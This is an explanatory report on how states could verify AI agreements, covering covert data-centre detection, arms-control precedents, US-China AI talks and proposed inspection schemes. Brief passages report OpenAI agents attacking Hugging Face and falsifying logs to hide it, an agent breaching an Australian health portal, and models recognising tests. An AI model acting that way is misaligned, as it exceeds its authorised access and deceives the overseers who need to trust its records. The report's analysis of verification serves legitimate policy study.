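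A state could also split a large training run across several small data centres, which Scher and Thiergart warn might need only perhaps 5,000 chips each. If those chips were H100s, each site would draw about 5 MW, within the range where Clymer's sample had no facilities. More efficient chips would make detection harder. If a new chip did three times as much computation per watt as an H100, a 10 MW site could hold the equivalent of 30,000 H100s rather than 10,000 and look much the same from above.

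### When a state hides the site

All these limits assume that the owner has not tried to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner has, nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. By the table's calculation, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

That range is a judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten say that their 10,000 figure relies on a single piece of open research and that deliberate concealment needs more study. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished capabilities. Baker and colleagues are also doubtful about relying on open sources and satellite images alone, because they expect well-guarded data centres that are underwater or otherwise hidden to be hard to detect this way.

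The Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007 shows that an agency can see a building without knowing what it is. American intelligence officials told reporters in April 2008 that they had found the building in satellite images, but its outer walls and roof disguised its purpose. They became confident that it was a reactor after obtaining photographs taken on the ground, including some from inside. Identifying a covert data centre might also require both satellite images to locate the building and a human source to explain its purpose.

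Instruments can pick up an underground site's noise, its electromagnetic signals or the vibrations from its cooling machinery. The sensors have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country. A state that knew about the sensors could also weaken the signals.

Some researchers are more optimistic about finding hidden chips, but they assume much more help from the states concerned. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that under an agreement, the United States and China could use chipmakers' customer records to locate 98.5% of existing chips. If applied to the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group acknowledges substantial uncertainty in its work on covert projects and says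 its members had different intuitions about them.

### Payments, intercepts and spies

A data centre leaves financial traces as well as physical ones. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, or $380 million for 10 MW. A 0.1 MW facility would cost about $3.8 million, which a ministry could easily fit into an ordinary equipment budget.

Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect chip rentals and hiring. Foreign banks may see a payment to an overseas cloud company or chip dealer. But if a ministry pays a domestic company in its own currency, there may be no foreign record. Bank records also rarely show what the buyer wanted the chips for, so they are more useful for identifying a company to investigate than for proving what it did.

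Intercepting the traffic between machines would reveal little, because the enormous amounts of data that chips exchange during training stay on a network inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the outside traffic to be modest and irregular, such as data downloads and software updates, and a careful operator could remove even these clues. Intercepting officials' conversations might reveal more, since they have to arrange budgets, staff and deliveries.

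The United States has also tracked shipments of AI equipment to see whether they ended up in China (Fortune, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*, 2025). Tracking could lead investigators to an address that isn't in any registry. It works only for equipment that the verifying state can reach before delivery, which would exclude most chips made and sold inside the inspected state.

Spies can learn what a building is for, as the photographs from Syria showed. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important because it will make technical collection cheap and widely available, and flood the world with disinformation and noise. The CIA has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The article also points out that counter-intelligence services could use AI to predict where officers will carry out secret work, so recruiting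 sources may become more dangerous.

There is no public estimate of how often any of these methods would find a covert AI project. Intelligence agencies keep their successes secret to protect their sources, and they can't count the projects they have missed.

### Research on eight chips

The AI research that Scher describes can be done in a far smaller facility than any in the table. In the 2025 analysis by Barnett that he cites, about half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need less than four days to do the roughly 10^21 FLOP involved.

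In practice, a laboratory would need more than eight chips, because many ideas fail and several teams work at once. But 50 teams with eight chips each would have only 400 chips, which they could keep in 50 buildings. Satellite images and electricity records would probably not reveal them.

Barnett's finding concerns the number of innovations, but some matter much more than others. Scher also cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that several of the most important innovations provide different benefits in small and large training runs. A secret programme would need a larger cluster to test such ideas. Physical searches are most likely to succeed at that stage, after much of the research is done.

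### Chinese military purchase notices

Documents can reveal projects that are too small to see from above. Foreign researchers have studied which AI systems China's military and state-owned defence companies buy, using the notices these buyers publish online for many of their purchases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has done some of the most detailed of this work.

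In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of CSET identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles and software for analysing intelligence, predicting when equipment would need repair and recognising targets. They estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Such an estimate has to extrapolate from public contracts, so it could be badly wrong if AI makes up a different share of secret ones.

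*Silicon Twist* (2022), by Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, could identify 97 AI chips in 24 public contracts from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. The contracts are good evidence of whose chips these buyers preferred, but they don't measure the military's computing power. Ninety-seven chips are also far too few for a large training run, which needs thousands.

For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined a much larger sample of 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. They found 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. About three quarters were companies or other suppliers outside the traditional state defence sector. Analysts can check such organisations' websites, patents and job advertisements, where a supplier may describe its work more openly than its military customer does.

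Journalists have used the same kind of record. In January 2024 Reuters reported on more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies had bought Nvidia's A100 chips, which the United States had restricted in 2022. One military unit in Wuxi asked for three A100s and, a few months later, one H100. Reuters could not find out who won the contracts or what the chips were for, because Chinese military tenders are often heavily redacted. In October 2025 it reported on a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models anyone can download. A tender shows what a unit wanted, but the unit may never have received a working system.

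China's military does not post its most sensitive purchases on a public website, and those are the contracts that would matter most to a verifying state. A laboratory that builds a system with its own staff may also have nothing to buy except standard equipment. The small orders in these studies are therefore weak evidence that no large military cluster exists. They are much better evidence that the listed purchases were real, since a military buyer has little reason to invent a routine order for three chips.

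Chinese researchers could study the United States in the same way, because American agencies also publish contract awards, with similar gaps for classified work.

Publishing the results can also lead a government to restrict access to the sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2023 that China had restricted foreign access to some commercial databases partly because of studies by American research groups, including CSET. Researchers who save copies of notices as they appear can still use them after the originals are removed.

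## What do direct exchanges between governments add?

Regular meetings between governments let officials question their counterparts, which an analyst reading documents can't do. For example, if a purchase notice shows that a military unit wanted three chips, officials can ask what the chips were for, and ask again at the next meeting. They can also compare any data they receive with what the other side provided last time.

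### How regular contact can expose an omission

A government that gives a false answer has to keep its later answers consistent with it. Suppose a ministry tells foreign visitors in March that 40 people work on its translation software, and in October another official mentions that the ministry closed the translation project two years ago. One of the officials may be mistaken, but the visitors can now ask what those 40 people were working on in March.

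Officials also learn who normally does what on the other side. If the same three engineers have answered questions about military image recognition for four years, a counterpart will notice when all three stop coming and nobody will say where they work, and will have a reason to ask why. Someone reading a staff list for the first time would not know that anyone was missing.

Visits bring outsiders into contact with people who have not rehearsed their answers. In January 1991, British and American experts toured Soviet biological laboratories that they suspected of weapons work. At Vektor, a laboratory in Siberia, a technician mentioned research on smallpox virus to David Kelly, a British member of the team. An international arrangement allowed only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow, to hold the virus. Vektor's senior staff could not properly explain the research, and they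 kept the visitors out of parts of the site. But the visitors knew which laboratories to ask for largely because a Soviet scientist had defected in 1989.

Contact can also mislead, because each side chooses whom to send and what they may say. In April 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and presented medical evidence for their government's claim that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, was among the American scientists who found the account plausible. A team he later led to the city showed in 1994 that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military facility.

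A ministry with a covert AI project could likewise send officials who knew nothing about it and would answer every question honestly.

### The Vienna Document: annual data and visits

The Vienna Document is a set of confidence-building measures for the armed forces of the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. States adopted it in 1990 and last revised it in 2011. It is a political commitment, so a state that breaks it does not violate a treaty.

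By 15 December each year, every state reports its land and air forces as they will be on 1 January. The report lists army units down to the brigade or regiment, with each unit's peacetime location, number of personnel and main weapons. Russia's report covers only its forces west of the Ural mountains.

Other states can then send a small team to a listed unit at about five days' notice. The commander describes the unit and shows the visitors its personnel and equipment, which they compare with the report. Each year, a state must accept one visit for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits. If visitors chose units at random, each unit would have at most a 1 in 60 chance of a visit in a given year.

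These visits test whether the report is correct, but they are a much weaker test of whether it is complete, because the visitors choose from units that the inspected state has listed. A separate kind of inspection lets a team search a chosen area for military activity that the state should have announced in advance, such as an exercise with 9,000 troops. A state has to accept only three of these inspections a year.

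A state can also ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other should reply within 48 hours. In February 2022, Ukraine used this procedure to ask Russia about its troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not reply in time, and it invaded less than two weeks later. Ukraine did not need the procedure to find the troops, because satellites had already shown them. But War on the Rocks (2026), an American security publication, argues that departures from expected behaviour can give early warning, and Russia's failure to reply would fit that description.

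The measures are easy to abandon because they are voluntary. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document.

### New START: a database and 25,000 notifications

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, linked its different kinds of data much more closely. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Every six months the two governments exchanged a database of the missiles, launchers and bombers that the treaty covered, listed by base. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number.

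Between exchanges, each government notified the other of changes, such as a missile moving from its base to a repair plant. Most notifications were due within about five days. The governments sent them through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, two offices they had agreed to set up in 1987. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

Each new database had to agree with the previous one and with every notification sent in between. If a base had 40 missiles in March, and the notifications recorded five arrivals and three departures, the September entry had to be 42. A government could still hide a missile it had never entered in the database. But if an inspector or a satellite found a 43rd missile, the other side would know which statement was false.

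Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year. At a missile base, the staff first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the staff opened it to let them count the warheads under their covers. Because the staff declared the numbers before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, the inspection might have exposed any false entry.

The system broke down in stages:

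1. Both sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed.
2. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and Russia stopped supplying the data and notifications. It said it would keep to the limits.
3. The United States withheld its own data in response, and in June 2023 it stopped most of its notifications.
4. The treaty expired in February 2026.

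The US State Department reported that it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2023, although it thought Russia probably had. US satellites could still count missile silos, but they could not see how many warheads were inside a missile. The exchanges and inspections had provided that information.

An AI agreement could apply the same arithmetic to the chips at declared sites, with a notification for each delivery or loss.

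### Joint seismic experiments

Scientists from rival states can also test a measuring method together, so that both sides know how far to trust it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country ratified it for many years. The American government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, judging by the strength of the seismic waves from its explosions.

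Seismologists outside the government doubted this. The rock under the American test site in Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger seismic signal in Kazakhstan, and anyone judging Soviet tests by the Nevada measurements would overestimate their size.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method used a cable lowered into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists used the rate at which it shortened to calculate the speed of the shock and then the size of the explosion. Seismic stations also recorded both explosions,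 so each government could compare the two methods.

The countries agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they signed it. The experiment gave both governments a better idea of how large an error to expect when they measured a test from a distance, but it did not look for undeclared tests.

The Group of Scientific Experts worked on how to detect nuclear tests. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976 with scientists nominated by governments on both sides of the Cold War. They designed a system for sharing seismic data and tested it in three large trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. The first involved 37 countries. States based much of the monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on this work. The treaty has never taken effect, but its network detected all six of North Korea's announced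 nuclear tests.

The scientists had therefore done much of the technical work before governments were ready to agree a ban. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar by running an agreed training job on a known set of chips and checking whether a proposed monitoring method detects it. Both governments would then have a measured error rate without either having to reveal another project. But an explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, whereas most methods for monitoring a training run need equipment or records inside the data centre. A successful joint trial would therefore be little help in finding an undeclared data centre.

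### American and Chinese talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology officials from the White House and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led the Chinese team. The two governments published separate accounts, in which the United States raised China's misuse of AI and China complained about American restrictions. The governments did not hold a second round of talks before President Biden left office.

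Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government offered the other a way to check that it was complying. A rule about who makes a decision is particularly hard to verify because compliance depends on procedures inside a secret command system.

The talks resumed in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Treasury Secretary Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, at the New York offices of JPMorgan Chase. According to War on the Rocks, American officials proposed a dialogue that each side would also use to notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state outlet Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. That description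 excludes the Geneva talks, which diplomats led. Trade and finance officials may have more influence with their leaders on chips, but they would know less about military projects.

The leaders then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel. They again published separate accounts, which differ even in the names they use. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence". China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), also from a state outlet, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had given no start date for the channel. The White House also did not say which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

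The Chinese and US armed forces have their own contacts. The two countries agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the first meeting of their working group, whereas Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) calls it the fourth. UA.News may mean the first since the September agreement, in which case the two accounts could both be correct.

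On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Discussions of testing could reveal more than the September text suggests, because an official who describes in detail how to test for a particular ability may show that their government already has a model worth testing for it.

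Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent described their spoken agreement on military AI to the American broadcaster CNBC. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's published account called for AI to stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

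The Czech report also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole, which the American government has not explained. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Did the November exchange take place?

The September agreement called for another exchange by November. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the upcoming meeting should address what developers must do before they release a system.

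No known official readout or major news report confirms that the meeting took place on 27 November or any other day that month, and no result is known. Good evidence, including the White House's statement, supports the claim that the meeting was due, but the exact date depends on one newspaper.

The Shenzhen summit makes the answer less clear. Bessent had said that American officials would discuss "super intelligence" with China there, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), so the governments may have counted those discussions as the promised exchange. They did discuss AI in November, but that is weaker than a separate meeting of officials with an agenda and a published result.

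China quickly publicised other talks that month. American and Chinese officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm trade, and News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry described the meeting the following day. The lack of a similar announcement about AI is slight evidence that the AI talks were late or did not happen. But governments often say less about security matters, so they might have met without announcing it.

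### What an incident channel could reveal

The channel between governments would carry warnings about accidents and attacks, so a government would have no reason to send a warning about a covert project that caused neither. The published terms also give the recipient no right to inspect anything. A government that doubted a warning could only ask further questions.

A warning could still reveal an undisclosed model by accident. If a government reported that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory and broken into foreign computers, using methods beyond those of any system known in that country, the recipient could infer that a more capable model exists. But companies routinely test unreleased models, so the warning alone would not show that the government was involved. A government that wanted to protect its own project could also send the warning without naming the developer, or send nothing.

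The channel may be more useful to a state that already has evidence. If investigators trace an attack on a hospital to servers in the other country, officials can ask who was responsible. A denial would be on record, and later evidence might contradict it. The United States used its line to Moscow somewhat like this on 31 October 2016, when President Obama warned Putin about cyber interference in the American election. The United States could not use the line to check the reply.

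No alert threshold has been published. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) also reports that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

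The choice of threshold would affect which incidents count. In 2026, for example, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The breach would probably count under Triolo's threshold, but it might not count under Chan's unless it had caused serious damage. Without a published rule, outsiders could not tell whether a government that stayed silent about such a case had broken the agreement.

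OpenAI was also slow to notify Australia, even though Australia is a close US ally and OpenAI had much less reason to hide the breach than a government would have to hide a covert project. A warning that has to pass from an American company to Washington and then to Beijing could take longer still. Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents.

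Reporting rules can't make a company report what it has not noticed. OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible only four days later, on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). VOA reports that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

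A warning reaches the other country only if the company notices the incident and tells its government, and that government decides to pass the news on. If each step happened 70% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration, the other country would hear about roughly a third of incidents. Months without a warning would therefore be weak evidence that nothing had happened. They would be even weaker evidence that no covert project existed, since most such projects might never cause an incident.

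### The case for starting small

Supporters mostly defend the dialogue for reasons other than detection. War on the Rocks presents it as a way to avoid accidental escalation and cites the American-Soviet hotline of 1963, which the two countries used to prevent miscalculations during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. The hotline led to the risk reduction centres that later carried New START's notifications, and in 2013 the governments extended the centres' work to cyber crises. A narrow channel can therefore acquire new uses, although this expansion took 50 years.

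Chan recommends "selective sharing", starting with limited information about worrying incidents and basing some discussions only on public material. He also thinks official talks matter because people on the Chinese side need approval from the top to take part, China Daily reports. At the same Brookings event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured technical exchanges that do not require either country to accept limits. One of his examples was how to test models that may behave differently when they recognise a test.

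James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was more sceptical. He said at that event that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data such negotiations would need, and he thought standards and guidelines were a more realistic subject for talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

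The sceptics are right to doubt the present arrangement as a means of detection. It has none of the features that made New START's exchanges informative, such as a fixed schedule, identified items and inspections that could catch a false entry. But the lack of data that Lewis objects to is also a reason for joint technical work. The seismologists in Geneva spent years collecting the data that treaty negotiators later needed. The work Sheehan proposes could begin without an agreement on what either country must declare.

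War on the Rocks warns that officials can come to value negotiating such measures more than what the negotiations achieve. Contact also tends to stop when governments most need it. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but UA.News reports that they made little use of it afterwards.

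## What verification systems have been proposed?

The talks between Washington and Beijing leave each government free to decide what it reveals. Researchers outside government have designed systems that would remove much of that freedom for large-scale AI work. No government is known to have adopted any of them.

Baker and colleagues offer tools for checking many possible rules, such as a requirement that developers test, before releasing a new model widely, how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Other designs start from a particular agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a ban on developing AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and fear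 that such a system would cause human extinction. Scher later examined how inspectors could check the draft's limits on research.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### What states would have to declare

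Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, a state declares how it uses large numbers of AI chips, preferably through technology that keeps its models and data secret. Inspectors then test four claims:

- The declared model and its outputs came from the data, code and chips that the state named.
- The model has the properties that the rule requires, such as a low score on a test of weapons knowledge.
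- Known data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- No hidden data centre or scattered collection of chips could carry out a violation.

If inspectors skipped the check on a model's origin, a state could hand over a harmless model for testing and keep the dangerous one.

The MIRI draft is stricter. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would ban another training run of that size. People could keep using existing models.

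The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. A laboratory with one permitted cluster could therefore secretly do a run that it should have reported, but it could not soon complete a banned one.

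Scher also proposes registering research plans. Organisations with the skills to do forbidden research, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, would declare themselves to inspectors, register relevant projects before starting them and submit the results before publication. Honest researchers would learn early if a project was forbidden. Anyone caught with an unregistered project would find it harder to claim a misunderstanding, because failing to register would itself be a breach.

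Plan A requires the two governments to locate all existing chips. They would then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, which the plan calls "whitesites", and let each other's auditors in.

### Who would check, and with what equipment

An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the MIRI agreement. A technical body would coordinate inspections, but the two governments would also carry out their own checks so that neither had to rely on the body's findings. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart note that such inspections need no new technology, so inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as a state let them in.

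Counting chips can confirm that they are still there, but not what they are being used for. Baker and colleagues propose six verification layers, three of which use equipment to check how the chips are being used.

Security features inside the chips could keep a record of each job for inspectors to analyse confidentially. This would reveal the most, but a state would have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed or made. Network taps would copy the data that chips send to one another, so inspectors could check whether the declared job would produce that traffic. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would require redesigned equipment.

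Power meters and similar sensors are another option. Inspectors would rerun part of a declared job on a small set of trusted chips to see whether it gives the same result, then check whether the declared jobs explain all the power the data centre used.

Suppose an operator declares jobs that should draw 8 MW for 20 days, but the meters record 9.5 MW. The extra 1.5 MW could supply about 1,500 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform about 10^24 FLOP in that time, which is the MIRI draft's threshold for a banned run. A faulty cooling system could also explain the extra power. To rule that out, inspectors would need a reliable estimate of the power each job should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

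They expect that a state could circumvent all the equipment-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence are available sooner, but their results are uncertain, as described earlier. Taps and meters also work only in buildings that inspectors know about.

Harack and colleagues propose a similar combination, in which each state would install simple verification devices in its data centres and the parties would jointly build one data centre that they had all inspected and trusted. A state could send encrypted records or a model there, and the shared machines would reveal only whether the state had followed the rules.

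Their report also judges how well states could verify different kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | If it began today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Verifiable | Verifiable |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Verifiable, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | Not verifiable | Possibly verifiable |
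| Regulate computing in data centres | Not verifiable | Verifiable |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues intend these judgements to hold under difficult conditions: they assume that developers can spread training over many sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work. The five years start only when states begin a serious effort.

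*Introducing Plan A*, a summary of the plan by the writer Scott Alexander, gives a more optimistic estimate of one to two years to prepare the technology for monitoring whitesites. Alexander wrote some of the plan's text and has recommended grants to organisations developing this technology, so his account is not independent. The two estimates may also refer to different stages, since a system that two rival armies trust requires much more than a device that works in one data centre.

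### How inspectors would look for omissions

The MIRI draft assigns the search for undeclared chips to member countries' intelligence agencies and police forces. They would combine compulsory reports from owners with supply records, electricity use, informants and short-notice inspections.

Scher's catalogue of 28 mechanisms shows how much easier it is to design checks for known organisations. Only eight are aimed at covert projects, and they include the interviews, rewards and sting operations discussed earlier. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves and five to declared chips. The other three would keep capable AI systems, algorithms and data away from people who might misuse them.

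Some checks on declared chips could still expose a hidden laboratory. A covert team might discover a better training method on a few secret chips, then want thousands more to use it at scale. Under most of the proposed rules, inspectors would monitor the largest data centres. If they reviewed the code for every large training run there, they could ask where an unfamiliar method came from. A state could avoid this review if it had a hidden data centre large enough for the training run.

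Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. If an agreement has frozen both research and training, a model that suddenly performs much better suggests that somebody has broken the rules. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate, because researchers cannot yet predict well how a change in training will affect a model's abilities. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes the scores less reliable. The tests would also miss covert projects, which would not hand over their models.

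For organisations that cooperate, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read all their research code and alert human inspectors only when it found something suspicious, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system had received all the code and that nobody had tricked it. A more traditional alternative is to station auditors inside each laboratory, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

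Scher informally estimates that outlawing frontier research would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. It seems most plausible for companies and academics, who would lose investors and risk prison, and much less plausible for a government's own secret project. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem.

### Lower thresholds make hiding easier

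Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals by dividing the work of enforcing an agreement into three tasks: preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, keeping new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. Besides the MIRI draft, three of the proposals set a limit on training: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all published in 2025. The other four describe ways to verify an agreement but don't specify a limit.

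The table combines their comparison with a calculation of how long 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of peak speed, would take to reach each limit. A site of that size is roughly the smallest that satellites reliably detect when nobody has tried to hide it.

| Proposal | Training run it would ban | Time to reach the limit with 10,000 H100-equivalents | Measures for finding hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
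| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | Above 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | Satellites, aircraft, power records, whistleblowers, interviews and informants, monitoring of researchers' jobs |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP | 1 month | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | Satellites, aircraft, power records |
| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | None listed |
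| Wasil and colleagues | Not set | – | Satellites, aircraft, power records, whistleblowers |
| Harack and colleagues | Not set | – | Satellites, aircraft, power records, whistleblowers, interviews and informants |
| Baker and colleagues | Not set | – | Satellites, aircraft, cyber and signals intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews and informants |
| Scher and Thiergart | Not set | – | Satellites, power records, ground sensors, cyber and signals intelligence, whistleblowers, interviews and informants, monitoring of researchers' jobs |

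Two of the four proposals that set a limit include no measure for finding hidden sites. Instead, Al Ramiah and colleagues would control chips through measures such as tracking production and restricting exports, and Aguirre would also register where chips are. These methods would do little about chips that a state had already hidden.

A high limit is much easier to enforce than a low one. One hundred H100s, which fit in a shipping container, could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months but would need almost 800 years for 10^27. Miotti and colleagues also propose limiting computing speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. Aguirre proposes 10^20, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A cluster that exceeded either limit would be fairly conspicuous unless its owner had worked to hide it.

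The drawback of a high limit is that it permits more powerful models, and nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for that reason. An agreement would also have to lower its limit as algorithms improved.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as limits fall, searching for hidden chips is the task most likely to fail. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, its operator can cut the power. If inspectors lose track of new chips, governments can stop the few factories that make them. Neither measure affects chips that inspectors have not found, and smaller sites are harder to find.

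Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and leave out ordinary consumer chips. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what states should do after finding a violation. Because progress on detection may be harder, they do not recommend that researchers drop the other tasks to concentrate on it.

### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

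Plan A allows for some chips being missed. The two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to the factories. They would also use chipmakers' customer records to trace existing chips, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they would find 98.5% of them.

The group also estimated, with 80% confidence, that China could divert chips amounting to between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal and acted competently. This estimate assumes that the United States carried out the plan well and obtained no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The 1.5% in Alexander's summary is just above the pessimistic end of this range.

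The middle estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In one version of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of that worldwide total would be used for AI research and development, so the open projects together would have roughly 200 times the hidden project's computing power.

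*Introducing Plan A* relies on that difference. It says that even a state that had hidden the whole 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Before then, the two governments would try to finish what they needed the deal for.

At 40% of peak speed, half a million H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in 14 hours and 10^27 in about two months, so a project of this size could break any of the limits in the table. Plan A says such a project would advance slowly, and the plan can tolerate one only if that is true.

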